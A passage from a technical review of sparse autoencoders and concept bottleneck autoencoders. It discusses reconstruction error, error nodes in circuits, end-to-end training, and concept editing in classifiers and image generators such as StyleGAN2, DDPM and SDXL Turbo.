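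PC1 also distorts the ranking of concepts. Suppose PC1 is the direction (1, 0) and the activation is (60, 0). One concept with the direction (1, 0) and a value of 60 reconstructs it exactly. So do two concepts with the directions (0.6, 0.8) and (0.6, −0.8) and a value of 50 each, because their second coordinates cancel. The top-k rule does not favor either solution as long as both concepts fit within the top k. But if a researcher deletes one of the two, the reconstruction becomes (30, 40) or (30, −40), with a large second coordinate that the original activation lacked.

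Concepts like these therefore look very important. In GPT-2, deleting one concept can raise the perplexity by 17%, about twice the effect of splicing in the whole SAE. On average, 47 of the 50 most important concepts in a GPT-2 SAE have no close match in an SAE trained with another random seed, compared with about 27 of 50 concepts picked at random. So a list of the most important concepts would mostly describe how one training run happened to rebuild PC1.

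An L1 penalty largely fixes this. In the example, the two concepts' values total 100, while the single concept's value is only 60, so the penalty favours the single concept. When Delisle and Tan added a small penalty to their top-k SAEs for GPT-2, the share of top-50 concepts that recurred in another run rose from 6% to 95%, while sparsity and reconstruction error changed by less than 1%.

### How the bypass works

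The bypass keeps PC1 away from the SAE altogether. Let m be the average activation and v the unit vector along PC1. The method works as follows:

1. Subtract m from the activation z and measure how far the result extends along v, which gives the number a = v·(z − m).
2. Remove that part, leaving r = z − m − av.
3. Encode and decode r with an SAE trained on such remainders, which gives r̂.
4. Pass m + av + r̂ to the later layers.

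The number a bypasses the concepts and reaches the original head unchanged, so the concept layer is no longer strictly a complete bottleneck. An explanation of the prediction has to either treat a as one more concept that is always active or leave its effect unattributed.

In return, the SAE can use its 64 active concepts for content. At tokens with massive activations, about 63 of the 64 active concepts in each of the standard SAEs for GPT-2, Pythia-1.4B and Qwen were partly aligned with PC1. At ordinary tokens, the number was about 3 in GPT-2 and 1 in Pythia-1.4B, but 27 in Qwen, so Qwen's SAE was losing capacity on nearly all of the text.

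Qwen's massive tokens also had much larger reconstruction errors. They make up 1.9% of its tokens, but their average squared error outside PC1 was 18 times that of ordinary tokens, so they accounted for about a quarter of that error. The bypass cut their error by 88%, and two-thirds of the total improvement came from them. In GPT-2, the error at massive tokens was already less than half the error at ordinary ones.

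When Delisle and Tan allowed only 63 concepts plus the extra number a, the SAE kept 99% of its improvement in reconstructing content, so a doesn't give Qwen an unfair advantage. With the bypass, splicing in the SAE degrades Qwen's predictions the least of the nine models. The bypass helps most of the other models only modestly. The table uses one SAE per model, so the smallest differences may be noise.

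Other ways of preparing the activations can also reduce the problem. OpenAI's SAEs for GPT-2 rescale every activation to the same length before encoding it, and hardly any error is hidden when it is measured on that scale. Qwen Scope, a public set of SAEs for Qwen models, was trained without extreme activations. Anyone who splices in one of those SAEs has to decide how to handle the tokens that have them.

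### What sets the cost

Allowing more active concepts or widening the dictionary improves reconstruction. In a GPT-2 experiment by Delisle and Tan, the standard settings left 15% of the content variance unexplained. Doubling the number of active concepts to 128 reduced this to 11%, and doubling the dictionary size reduced it to 13%. Halving either one raised it to 18%.

These improvements generally carry over to the model's predictions. Gao and colleagues varied the dictionary size while holding the number of active concepts fixed, and found that splice cost and KL divergence both fell smoothly as the reconstruction error fell. This relationship did not hold when they changed the number of active concepts after training. As the dictionary grows, the reconstruction error seems to level off above zero, at a lower value if more concepts can be active. A user can therefore always improve fidelity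 by allowing more active concepts, but this makes the explanation longer, and good reconstruction becomes trivial as the number of active concepts approaches the number of dimensions.

Larger models' activations are harder to reconstruct. In the GPT-4 family, Gao and colleagues needed wider dictionaries to reach the same error on larger models when they held the number of active concepts constant.

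The effect of depth is less regular. Mendoza-Smith compared ordinary SAEs with 64 active concepts at two depths in each of three models. In Qwen2.5-3B, the loss recovered was 98.3% at layer 12 and 93.6% at layer 24. In Llama-3.2-1B, it was about the same at layers 6 and 12, at 95.2% and 95.8%. In Pythia-70M, it fell from 94.7% at layer 3 to below zero at layer 5, the last layer, so the reconstruction raised the loss more than zeros did. This is possible because zeros just before the output lead to a vague guess, and a confident wrong prediction has a higher loss than a vague one. The loss from zeroing probably changes with depth too, so these scores don't show how much the loss added by inserting the SAE changes.

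The kind of activation also matters. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that SAEs for attention outputs in Qwen3-4B explained a large share of the variance but preserved the model's performance less well than SAEs for the residual stream or for feed-forward outputs. The paper suggests that this is because attention layers encode relations between tokens, and these relations are spread out and harder to recover.

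Replacing several layers adds further damage. When *ReSAE* (2026) replaced four layers of Pythia-1.4B at once, using its best SAEs with 320 active concepts, cross-entropy rose from 2.260 to 2.398, a 15% rise in perplexity. This figure is optimistic because each SAE received the clean activation from the original model. In a normal run, the second SAE has to encode an activation that the first has already distorted, and the total damage can differ from the sum of the damage each SAE does alone. The paper calls this difference *overinteraction*. Its best SAEs explained less variance than ordinary ones at every sparsity level, so explained variance was again a poor guide to how well the predictions were preserved.

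Finally, reconstruction error depends on the text. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Sparse Autoencoder with Dynamic Attention*, trained SAEs for GPT-2 on web pages and tested them on both web pages and Wikipedia articles. For a top-k SAE with 3,072 concepts, the normalised reconstruction error was 0.014 on web pages and 0.024 on Wikipedia, about 70% higher. Both are ordinary English prose, so the error could plausibly be higher still on computer code or a rare language.

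### What a low average cost leaves open

If replacing a model's activations with the autoencoder's reconstructions raises its next-token loss only slightly, that is good evidence that the reconstructions preserve most of what the model uses to predict typical text. But the loss is an average over tokens. GPT-2's loss rises by 0.0805 nats per token, which makes a typical passage of 100 tokens about 3,000 times less probable. Every correct token could have lost 8% of its probability, or 99 could be unaffected and one could be 3,000 times less likely. The second case would be much worse if that token was the answer to a question.

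*Line of Sight* (2025) shows that an SAE can recover loss well on average and still cause the model to fail a task. It tested SAEs in a model that takes both images and text. The loss recovered on held-out conversations about images was fairly competitive with results for text-only models. Splicing in the SAE only at image tokens slightly lowered the model's accuracy on questions about pictures. Splicing it in at all tokens lowered accuracy almost to chance, and the model no longer gave coherent answers. The researchers suspect the cause was a mismatch between the training data, mostly image captions with simple instructions, and the test, which used complex multiple-choice questions.

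The usual test could also miss errors that build up as a model generates text, because it gives the model the correct preceding text at every step. During generation, the model has to continue from its own output, including any mistakes.

A small increase in next-token loss also doesn't show that the concepts are good. Karvonen and colleagues trained more than 200 SAEs of seven types and evaluated them on eight tests. One test was loss recovered, and several others were closer to practical uses. One of these checks whether changing a few concepts can make a model place Paris in Japan while it still answers that people in Paris speak French. Another measures whether deleting a few concepts can stop a classifier of professions from relying on gender.

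SAEs that reconstructed activations better at a given sparsity did not reliably do better on these tests. *Matryoshka* SAEs must reconstruct activations from small subsets of their concepts as well as from the full set. They did slightly worse on the standard measures, but at typical sparsity levels they were the best type on five of the eight tests, including the one about Paris. Karvonen and colleagues conclude that a good balance of sparsity and fidelity is necessary but not sufficient.

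An SAE's concepts can get worse as it becomes sparser, through a process called *feature absorption*. Every pig is a mammal, so an SAE with separate concepts for "pig" and "mammal" activates both whenever a text mentions a pig. It can avoid activating one of them by building the mammal direction into "pig" and using the other concept for "mammal except pig". The reconstruction can be just as good with one fewer active concept, so the SAE scores better on the standard measures. But on a sentence about pigs, the concept labelled "mammal" would be inactive and get no credit for the prediction.

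Simpler methods beat SAEs on several of the practical tests. Delisle and Tan also cite Chanin's 2026 critique, *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, which found that several benchmark measures are noisy and do not track whether an SAE has recovered the true concepts.

Delisle and Tan's own test is easier to interpret because it keeps the SAE fixed. They tried to switch a model's choice between "is" and "are" by copying the values of five concepts from a sentence with a different subject. An edit counted as a success only if it switched the verb and copying from a sentence in which some other noun had changed did not. In Pythia-1.4B, no edits succeeded when the five concepts came from the 50 most important ones. After they removed concepts aligned with PC1 from the ranking, 32% succeeded, although the SAE and the performance lost by inserting it were the same. In Gemma-2-2B, where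 PC1 is less dominant, about 65% succeeded with either ranking.

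## Restoring the reconstruction error or training to reduce it

A researcher can remove an SAE's fidelity loss completely by adding back whatever the decoder missed. The missing part is the *error term*, e = z − ẑ, so that

z = b_dec + c₁d₁ + c₂d₂ + … + e

When the reconstruction error is added back to the SAE's output, the original head receives exactly the activation it would have received without the SAE, so it returns the original output. The explanation then applies to the model people use, but it attributes part of the output to an error vector that has no label.

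In the made-up example, the error term is (3, 1) − (2.8, 0.5) = (0.2, 0.5). It contributes −0.1 to the output of the head 2z₁ − z₂ + 0.5, which brings the bottlenecked score of 5.6 back to the original 5.5.

Once the error is restored, the output matches the original model's exactly, however poor the SAE is. Even an SAE that decoded every activation to zero would give a score of 5.5, with 5 points coming from the error and 0.5 from the bias. A better test of the SAE is how much of the output comes from the error.

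Restoring the error can also change the concepts' contributions if the head is nonlinear, because the slopes are then computed at z instead of ẑ. In the earlier example with a ReLU head, the concepts' contributions all fall to zero.

Adding the error back also makes edits harder to interpret. Suppose a researcher sets concept 1 to zero and leaves the error term unchanged. The decoded part becomes (0, 0.5), and adding the error gives (0.2, 1), for a score of −0.1. The 0.2 is a part of concept 1 that the encoder missed, and no change to the code can remove it. Without it the score would be −0.5, so this test slightly understates how much the model relies on what concept 1 represents.

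### Error nodes in a circuit

Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, used error terms to trace how Pythia-70M makes verbs agree with their subjects. They trained SAEs on the attention output, the feed-forward output and the residual stream of every layer, each with 64 times as many concepts as input dimensions. The errors accounted for 1–15% of the variance. At each token, they treated every concept and error term as a *node* in the model's computation, which left the computation unchanged.

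The researchers scored the nodes using pairs of inputs such as "The teacher" and "The teachers". The output to explain was the log-probability of "are" minus that of "is". A node's effect is the change in this output when the node takes its value from the second input and everything before it keeps its value from the first. Running the model once per node would take too long, so they estimated the effect with integrated gradients, using ten points between the node's two values.

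The nodes with the largest effects form a *circuit*. To test a circuit, Marks and colleagues set all other nodes to their average values and measured how much of the model's performance remained, on a scale from 0 (no better than averaging every node) to 1 (as good as the full model). Circuits with fewer than 100 nodes preserved most of the performance, while circuits built from neurons needed about 1,500 to preserve half.

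The researchers point out that the comparison puts neurons at a disadvantage, because an error node is a whole vector and can carry as much information as many neurons. They therefore repeated the test without error nodes. Removing the residual stream errors severely disrupted the model and limited how well any circuit could perform. Removing only the errors of the attention and feed-forward outputs disrupted the model less, probably because the residual stream carries information around those layers.

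The errors alone weren't enough to do the task, though. Deleting a few nodes from the circuit eliminated the model's performance even when every error term stayed in place. So the model needed both the concepts and at least some of the errors.

One circuit handles sentences such as "The athlete that the managers like", where the next verb has to agree with "athlete". Some of its concepts detect whether the subject is singular or plural and promote matching verbs. Others detect the boundaries of the clause "that the managers like" and help carry the information about the subject to the end of the clause. This account is easy to follow, but the circuit has 86 nodes, some of them error nodes, and preserves only 21% of the model's performance. Marks and colleagues noticed that error nodes generally accounted for a smaller share of the total effect when the SAEs were better, and suggested that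 this share could measure SAE quality.

Keeping the error terms also lets researchers edit the original model instead of a degraded copy. Marks and colleagues trained a classifier on Pythia-70M's activations to tell professors from nurses, using biographies in which every professor was a man and every nurse a woman. The circuit behind its predictions contained 67 concepts. The researchers inspected each one, judged 55 irrelevant to the profession, and deleted them. The table shows the results on a balanced set of biographies, in percent. If a classifier ignored gender, its predictions would match the person's gender about half the time.

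| Classifier | Correct profession | Answer matches gender | Accuracy for worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9 | 87.4 | 24.4 |
| 55 concepts deleted | 88.5 | 54.0 | 76.0 |
| Deleted, then trained further | 93.1 | 52.0 | 89.0 |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0 | 49.4 | 91.9 |

Deleting named concepts removed almost all of the classifier's reliance on gender, so it can't have been getting much information about gender from the error terms. But gender is a common attribute that an SAE is likely to learn, and a rarer attribute might be represented mostly in the error terms.

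### Replacement models

Anthropic's attribution graphs (2025) use error nodes in larger models. The researchers build a *replacement model* by swapping the feed-forward layers for trained sparse substitutes, whose concepts can write to several later layers. For the prompt they want to explain, they add error nodes that supply the difference between the original layers' outputs and the substitutes' outputs, and they copy the attention patterns from the original run. The replacement model's output then exactly matches the original model's on that prompt. Because the researchers copy the attention patterns, the graph doesn't explain why the model attended to one token rather than another.

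An error node in such a graph affects later nodes, but nothing leads into it because it is the difference between two vectors, so tracing a prediction backwards stops there. Even modest errors can therefore hide much of the path from input to output. If a quarter of the input to every node came from errors, 75% of the output would trace back to concepts after one step, but only 0.75⁴, or about 32%, after four. A reported error share is useful only if it is clear whether it counts only direct inputs to the output or whole paths through the network.

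### What the error contains

Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) found in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* that the reconstruction error has a good deal of structure. Leaving it unnamed could therefore do more harm than if it were mostly noise. For public SAEs on Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 8B, they fit a linear regression that predicts the error vector from the original activation, using 150,000 activations to fit it and 97,000 others to test it. The regression explained between 15% and 72% of the error's variance, depending on the SAE, and typically about half. A second regression, for the squared length of the error, usually explained 70–95% of the variance.

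Predictable errors could come from concepts that the SAE hasn't learned. If its dictionary has no concept for the direction (0, 1), the activation (z₁, z₂) leaves an error of (0, z₂), which is a linear function of the activation. A wider dictionary could include the missing concept.

Other errors are harder to predict. Suppose the dictionary contains both directions but the SAE can use only one at a time. It then decodes (3, 1) as (3, 0) and (1, 3) as (0, 3), so the error is the smaller coordinate. No linear regression can reproduce this rule, and making the dictionary wider wouldn't necessarily help.

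Shrinkage may explain some of the error's predictability, but not all of it. The decoded activations from the Gemma SAEs were about 10% too short. If shrinkage were the only cause of the error, the predicted error would point in the same direction as the activation and their cosine similarity would be near 1, but it was about 0.5.

When Engels and colleagues compared SAEs with the same number of active concepts at middle layers, widening the dictionary reduced only the linearly predictable part of the error. The rest stayed roughly constant over several orders of magnitude of width. If this continues, some error will remain however wide the dictionary gets, which fits the floor that Gao and colleagues saw. The pattern was less clear at other layers, where the unpredictable part also fell somewhat. Allowing more active concepts also reduced the unpredictable part.

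The published version of *Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* proposes that some of the error is *introduced error*, which the SAE creates, instead of being left over from concepts it missed. The evidence that the predictable and unpredictable parts of the error differ in kind is suggestive but not strong. Engels and colleagues trained a new SAE on each part of the error of one SAE for Gemma 2 9B, where the two parts were about equally large. The new SAEs left 54% of the variance unexplained for the predictable part and 59% for the unpredictable part. By automated scoring, concepts from the predictable part were also about 5 percentage points easier to describe. These gaps would probably be larger if one part consisted of missed concepts and the other of introduced error.

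Both parts of the reconstruction error affect predictions, including the part that wider dictionaries don't seem to reduce. Engels and colleagues added each part back to the decoded activation separately and measured how much of the increase in loss from inserting the autoencoder disappeared. Each part's effect was roughly proportional to its size, with perhaps a slightly larger effect for the predictable part.

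Engels and colleagues tried a better encoder, keeping the dictionary fixed and choosing the active concepts with a slower, step-by-step search. This reduced the total unexplained variance by 3–5% but left the unpredictable part of the error almost unchanged. They had more success using the outputs of SAEs at earlier points in the network, which predicted up to about 10% of the total error. In a circuit, this could connect a small part of an error node to earlier, named concepts.

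The size of the error also varies predictably from token to token. Wide SAEs mostly have high error on the same tokens as narrow ones, so switching to a somewhat wider SAE is unlikely to fix a poor explanation of one prediction.

### Are SAE errors worse than random errors?

Gurnee reported in 2024 that SAE errors do more harm than their size suggests. He replaced activations either with SAE reconstructions or with random points at the same distance from the original. The reconstructions changed the model's output about 2 to 4.5 times as much as the random points did, measured by KL divergence. Gurnee called the errors "pathological" because the SAE seemed to systematically lose something the later layers depend on.

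Engels and colleagues recount later experiments by Heimersheim and Mendel and by Lee and Heimersheim, in which the gap disappears if the random error points along the difference between two real activations. The original result may therefore reflect the properties of random directions more than those of SAEs.

Random errors can be so harmless because most of the error can fall in coordinates the head doesn't use. Suppose an activation has 768 coordinates and the head uses only two of them. On average, a random error of length 1 has 2/768 of its squared length in those two coordinates, or a length of about 0.05. The difference between two real activations could easily be much larger there, because the network uses those coordinates to distinguish its inputs.

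The follow-up makes SAE errors look less strange, but it doesn't make them smaller. The model may well respond to an error that acts like a difference between two real inputs. Such errors also mean that researchers can't estimate an SAE's fidelity loss by adding random noise of the same size.

### Training for the output

Another approach is to include the original head in the SAE's training, so that the errors that remain do less damage. End-to-end SAEs, which Braun and others introduced in 2024, compare the outputs of the original and bottlenecked models. In the version that Deshpande (2026), in *Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders*, describes, the loss has the form

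L = ‖z − ẑ‖² + β × KL(original output, bottlenecked output) + sparsity penalty

where β sets the importance of the output. The head stays frozen, but each training step has to run it and send gradients back through it, which is expensive for a large model. Karvonen proposed a cheaper method in 2025, a short round of fine-tuning on both KL divergence and reconstruction error. According to Deshpande, it recovers much of the benefit.

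Such training directly targets the gap between the two models' outputs, and the SAE no longer needs to use capacity on parts of the activation that the head ignores. But because training also pushes the concepts towards the right output, a concept's effect on the output is no longer the independent check that Bricken and colleagues valued in ordinary SAEs.

A more serious objection is that the bottlenecked model may compute the right output differently from the original model. Suppose the head is g(z) = z₁ + z₂ and the activation is (3, 1), for a score of 4. A decoder that returned (1, 3) would also give a score of 4, but the coordinates' contributions would have changed from 3 and 1 to 1 and 3.

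In a language model, the two coordinates might feed different later layers. One might help the model recall that Paris is the capital of France, while the other helps it copy "Paris" from earlier in the text. An SAE trained only on the output could strengthen copying and weaken recall without changing the answer, and the explanation would then give the wrong reason for that answer.

Keeping the reconstruction term partly addresses the problem. In the example, the decoded activation is 2.83 away from the original, which has a length of 3.16, so even a modest penalty on reconstruction error would discourage this solution. If the decoded activation is close enough to the original, the Lipschitz bound also limits how much the later activations can change, though the bound may be too loose to be useful in a deep network. Researchers can also penalise differences in the later layers' activations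 during training, which discourages solutions that reach the right output through a different computation.

Defenders can also reply that the same objection applies to ordinary SAEs, since their errors can shift the balance between routes and nothing in their training discourages this. None of these replies shows that a particular SAE preserves the original route. To test that, a researcher would need to compare intermediate activations, or change something inside the original model and check that the output responds as the explanation predicts.

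### Preserving what a new readout can recover

Deshpande's own method does not use the original head during training. It is designed to preserve *linear readouts*, which are regressions that predict a quantity from the activations. During training, it draws random target quantities and fits one readout to the original activations and another to the decoded ones. It then adds the disagreement between their predictions to the reconstruction error.

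A new readout can undo changes that the original head can't. If a decoder always swapped the two coordinates, turning (3, 1) into (1, 3), a new readout could swap its weights and still return 5.5, but the original head, 2z₁ − z₂ + 0.5, would return −0.5. Deshpande therefore keeps the reconstruction term, which rules out such swaps, and tests separately whether the frozen model still works.

He trained three pairs of SAEs on GPT-2's residual stream after block 8, each with 16,384 concepts and about 32 active per token. Each pair had an ordinary SAE and a decoder-preserving one, which started from the same random values and were trained on the same text. Their reconstruction errors were nearly identical, with the decoder-preserving SAE's lower by at most 0.3%. The table compares them in other respects.

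| Pair | Readout disagreement | Output KL as a multiple of the ordinary SAE's | Accuracy on the name task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.6% lower | 0.991 | 2.4 points lower |
| 2 | 11.4% lower | 0.974 | 0.9 points lower |
| 3 | 10.8% lower | 0.978 | 1.5 points lower |

On ordinary web text, the bottlenecked model's output was 1–3% closer to the original's in all three pairs. Such a small improvement isn't surprising for a method that doesn't train on the output.

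The name task uses sentences like "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", where the right continuation is "Mary". The original GPT-2 chose the correct name 99.7% of the time. The decoder-preserving SAEs did worse on this task than the ordinary ones in every pair, although they had lower KL divergence on web text. As with splice cost, an SAE can have a better average but worse results on the predictions someone wants to explain, and the same could happen with an end-to-end SAE.

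The benefit for readouts was uneven too. The decoder-preserving SAE was clearly better for 67–69% of random targets, and the ordinary one was clearly better for 9–10%. The concepts did not become cleaner either. In a test on Pythia-160M, classifiers limited to five concepts did very slightly worse with the decoder-preserving SAE. The main results come from one layer of one small model, so they are better evidence that an SAE can improve on one of these goals without improving on another than of how often this happens.

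### A free channel beside the named concepts

The leftover error can be especially large when people choose the concepts in advance, because a list such as "beard" and "eyes" can't describe everything in an activation. Ding, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Concept-SAE*, handle the remainder in image classifiers with a second set of concepts that have no assigned meaning. They call these *free tokens*. The decoded activation is the sum of a named part and a free part:

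ẑ = ẑ_named + ẑ_free

The training has four steps:

1. A vision-language model marks whether each chosen concept is present in an image, and a segmentation model outlines where it is.
2. An encoder learns to predict both from the frozen classifier's activations, giving each concept a score between 0 and 1 and a mask that shows its location.
3. With this encoder frozen, a decoder learns to rebuild the activation from the scores and masks.
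4. A second encoder and decoder, with 36 free tokens and an L1 penalty, learn to rebuild what the first pair missed.

This order fits the named concepts to the activation before the free tokens. If both were trained together, the free tokens could also encode beards, and changing the "beard" score might then have little effect. Some error remains even after the fourth step, but the free tokens are easier to study than a raw error vector. A person can look at the images that activate each token most, and Ding and colleagues found some meaningful tokens this way. But a free token's contribution is as unexplained as an error term's until someone names the token.

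Ding and colleagues tested whether the named part focuses on the region its concepts describe, using facial concepts on CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs. They divided the named part's reconstruction error in the background by its error on the face. At three layers of ResNet-18, this ratio was between 1.40 and 1.47, compared with 0.98 to 1.02 for an older method that represents each concept as a vector and isn't trained on masks. The named part was therefore relatively better at reconstructing faces, as intended. Because the ratio also depends on how hard each region is to reconstruct, the comparison between methods is more informative than the ratios alone.

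Each mask contains many numbers, which leaves more room for information leakage than a single score does. Masks also suit concepts that can be outlined in an image, and Ding and colleagues acknowledge that abstract or widely spread concepts are harder to include. Mistakes by the labelling models could also impose a concept on the classifier that it doesn't use.

Ding and colleagues also edited the named concepts in classifiers that predict a person's gender. For men misclassified as women, they raised the scores for concepts such as "beard" and "Adam's apple" to 1, and for women misclassified as men, they lowered those scores to 0. Decoding the edited scores and passing the result to the rest of the network corrected some of the mistakes. In a vision transformer, the edits worked better at deeper layers.

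They take this as evidence that unclear concept activations caused the mistakes. But the classifier has only two possible answers, so any edit that pushes it strongly enough away from the wrong one will correct the mistake, whatever its cause. Making edits of the same size to unrelated concepts would be a useful control.

A simpler check would be to decode the misclassified images without editing the scores. The decoded activation still differs from the original, and that difference alone could change some predictions. Ding and colleagues show that the free tokens improve the reconstructions, but they don't report how often the classifier's prediction stays the same with unedited scores. Without that figure, it is hard to tell how many of the corrections came from the edits.

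## A concept layer in the middle of an image generator

An image generator turns random numbers, sometimes together with a text prompt, into a picture. Researchers can cut it in two and insert an autoencoder, as with a classifier, but the original head then produces a whole image from the decoded activation. A 256 by 256 pixel colour image consists of 196,608 numbers, so there is no single score to divide among the concepts. Researchers usually alter a concept instead and see how the picture changes.

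In *Interpretable Generative Models through Post-hoc Concept Bottlenecks*, Kulkarni, Yan and colleagues (2025) insert a *concept bottleneck autoencoder* (CB-AE) into a frozen generator. Unlike an SAE, a CB-AE learns concepts such as "smiling" from labels, and its code isn't sparse. But it makes the problem of reconnecting a concept layer to a frozen network easy to see, because any damage shows up in the picture.

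### What the code contains

For a yes-or-no concept, the code has two numbers, a logit for "yes" and a logit for "no". If the logits for "smiling" are 2 and −1, the probability of a smile is about 95%. A concept with more than two options has a logit for each option, so hair colour, with four options, has four.

The main experiments on faces use 16 numbers to represent eight yes-or-no concepts, including "smiling", "mouth open" and "wearing lipstick". Another 40 numbers have no assigned meaning and carry whatever else the decoder needs, like the free tokens of Ding and colleagues. Kulkarni and colleagues looked at the images that activate these 40 numbers most strongly and found one number for sunglasses and one for earrings. Most of the code is still unnamed, so the named concepts explain only part of each picture.

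To edit a picture, the user swaps a concept's two logits, here from (2, −1) to (−1, 2), decodes the new code, and passes the result to the rest of the generator. Swapping keeps the logits in a range the decoder was trained on, and the user doesn't have to choose how strong to make the edit.

### Five training losses

Training needs no real photographs, because the frozen generator supplies the images. A separate classifier labels the concepts in each one. These labels are called *pseudo-labels* because no person has checked them. Only the autoencoder's weights change, and five losses guide them:

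1. The *activation loss* is the squared difference between the original activation and the decoded one. It keeps the decoded activation close to what the original head normally receives.
2. The *image loss* is the squared difference between the pictures that the head draws from the two activations. It protects the output itself.
3. The *concept loss* compares the named part of the code with the pseudo-labels, so that "smiling" tracks smiles.
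4. The *edit loss* swaps a randomly chosen concept, generates the edited picture and compares the classifier's labels for it with the intended ones. It makes edits take effect.
5. The *cycle loss* encodes the edited activation again and compares the new code with the intended labels. It keeps the encoder consistent with the decoder.

The last two losses also help keep named concepts out of the unnamed numbers. An edit doesn't change those numbers, so a smile stored there would remain after an attempt to remove it.

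The edit loss shares a drawback of end-to-end training. It trains the decoder to turn the "smiling" logits into smiles, so a successful edit is weak evidence that the original generator represented smiling as a separate concept.

### Concept accuracy and successful edits

Kulkarni and colleagues tested CB-AEs in three types of generative adversarial network (GAN), which generate an image in one pass, and in DDPM, a diffusion model that removes noise from an image over many steps. The generators were trained on images of celebrity faces (CelebA and its high-resolution version, CelebA-HQ) or birds (CUB).

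*Concept accuracy* is how often the code agrees with a separate, more accurate set of classifiers. To measure edits for each target, such as "smiling", the researchers edited 5,000 activations whose pictures didn't show it, then counted how many of the pictures showed it afterward. The table shows some of the results, in percent. The last two columns are for a different editing method, explained below.

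| Generator and images | Concept accuracy | Edits by swapping | Edits by optimisation | Concept controller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic GAN, CelebA | 86.6 | 47.3 | 61.1 | 51.1 |
| StyleGAN2, CelebA-HQ | 86.0 | 40.3 | 61.7 | 68.0 |
| DDPM, CelebA-HQ | 89.8 | 23.5 | 50.5 | 56.7 |
| StyleGAN2, CUB | 81.3 | 10.5 | 65.1 | 44.7 |
| DDPM, CUB | 72.4 | 25.6 | 36.9 | 44.5 |

The encoder identifies concepts fairly well, though guessing would be right roughly 50% of the time because the concepts were chosen to be present about as often as absent. Swapping logits fails more often than it works, and success varies by concept. In StyleGAN2, 66% of edits to "smiling" succeeded but only 17% of edits to "female", and human raters gave similar figures (77% and 18%). As with Ding and colleagues' edits, decoding alone may account for some of the successes.

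The quality of the pseudo-labels matters a lot. The table's results use pseudo-labels from classifiers trained on labelled photographs. When CLIP labelled the images for StyleGAN2 on CelebA-HQ from the concept names alone, concept accuracy fell from 86% to 67% and successful swaps from 40% to 21%. A version of CLIP adapted with 128 labelled photographs raised accuracy to 76% but barely increased successful swaps.

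The best place to insert the CB-AE also differs from that in a classifier. In the basic GAN, edits succeeded 47% of the time with the CB-AE near the middle, but only 27% with it close to the output, where few layers are left to turn a changed activation into a changed face.

### Image quality before and after insertion

The usual measure of image quality is the *Fréchet Inception distance* (FID). A vision network turns each generated image and each real photograph into a vector, and FID compares the averages and spreads of the two collections. Lower is better. (Interpreto's activation metric of the same name also compares whole collections, but it isn't the same measure.)

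For StyleGAN2 on CelebA-HQ, inserting the CB-AE raised FID from 7.66 to 9.52, and editing by swapping raised it to 9.65. For an earlier method that trains the whole generator with a concept layer from the start, the reported rise was only from 9.0 to 9.1, but that method took 50 GPU-hours, compared with 14 for the CB-AE.

The image loss accounts for part of this result. Without the image loss or the two editing losses, FID was 15.18. Adding the image loss lowered it to 11.27, and then adding the editing losses lowered it to 9.52. With pseudo-labels from CLIP, the image loss helped again, but the editing losses raised FID from 9.88 to 12.82, so their effect on quality isn't consistent.

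### Editing without the decoder

Kulkarni and colleagues' *optimisation-based intervention* edits the activation instead of the code. For an activation z and a desired set of concepts c*, it looks for a small change δ that makes the encoder E read c*:

minimise the concept loss between E(z + δ) and c*, with every coordinate of δ between −0.1 and 0.1

The search takes 50 gradient steps, though 10 work about as well. The head then draws the picture from z + δ.

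Attackers use the same technique to fool classifiers with tiny changes to an image, so the search could find a change that alters the encoder's reading and nothing else. The success rates in the table don't count such cases as successes, because they depend on what a separate classifier detects in the finished picture. Optimisation succeeds more often than swapping for every generator.

It also leaves FID at 7.67, almost exactly the original value. This kind of edit doesn't use the CB-AE's decoder, so the decoder's errors can't reach the picture, but the picture also no longer depends on the code. The FID therefore doesn't show that the CB-AE has stopped causing damage.

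Since the decoder isn't needed, Kulkarni and colleagues also trained the encoder alone, using only the concept loss. This *concept controller* takes 6 GPU-hours to train, identifies concepts about as accurately as the CB-AE, and often edits better.

But the concept controller explains less than the CB-AE. With a CB-AE, the head receives only what the decoder builds from the code, so the picture depends on the "smiling" logits. With a controller, the generator runs as if the controller weren't there. A reading of 95% for "smiling" shows that the activation contains information about a smile, which the generator may or may not use. A successful edit is evidence that the generator uses it, but the search finds a different change for every image and doesn't produce a fixed direction for "smiling" or a list of contributions that add up to the picture.

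### Different pixels, same content

A classifier's fidelity loss is a difference between scores, and its size has a clear meaning because a large enough change alters the classifier's answer. Pictures are harder to compare. Suppose a row of pixels alternates between black and white, as in a close-up of a striped shirt. Moving the shirt one pixel to the right makes every pixel in the row as wrong as it can be, but nobody would notice. Removing a smile might change only 1% of the pixels, so the average difference would be tiny even though the smile was what we wanted to explain.

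FID avoids the problem of shifted pixels but, like Interpreto's metric, doesn't compare individual pairs. The increase from 7.66 to 9.52 therefore shows that the CB-AE's faces, as a collection, are somewhat less like real photographs, but not how closely each face resembles the one the original generator would have produced from the same random numbers.

Perceptual measures compare pairs of images. *LPIPS* measures the distance between two images' activations in a vision network, which matches human judgements of similarity better than pixel differences do. CLIP similarity compares the images' vectors in CLIP's shared space and is less sensitive to small details. Each measure ignores some differences, so the right one depends on the explanation. If the explanation is about smiles, the most relevant figure is how often the smile is the same in the original and bottlenecked images, which LPIPS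 does not measure.

Edits have the same problem. Kulkarni and colleagues point out that their success rate doesn't measure unintended changes outside the known concepts, so an edit that makes a face smile but also changes its hair still counts as a success.

### SAEs inside diffusion models

In *One-Step is Enough*, Surkov, Wendler and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs on SDXL Turbo, a text-to-image diffusion model that can produce a picture in a single step. Its network is a *U-Net*, which shrinks the image to a coarse grid and then enlarges it. Eleven transformer blocks along the way bring in information from the prompt. For their SAEs, the researchers chose the four blocks that affected the picture most.

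Each block has its own top-k SAE, which encodes the block's *update*, its output minus its input. Whatever the block passes along unchanged therefore bypasses the SAE. The update is a 16-by-16 grid of vectors with 1,280 numbers each. The SAE encodes each grid position separately, which shows where in the picture a concept is active.

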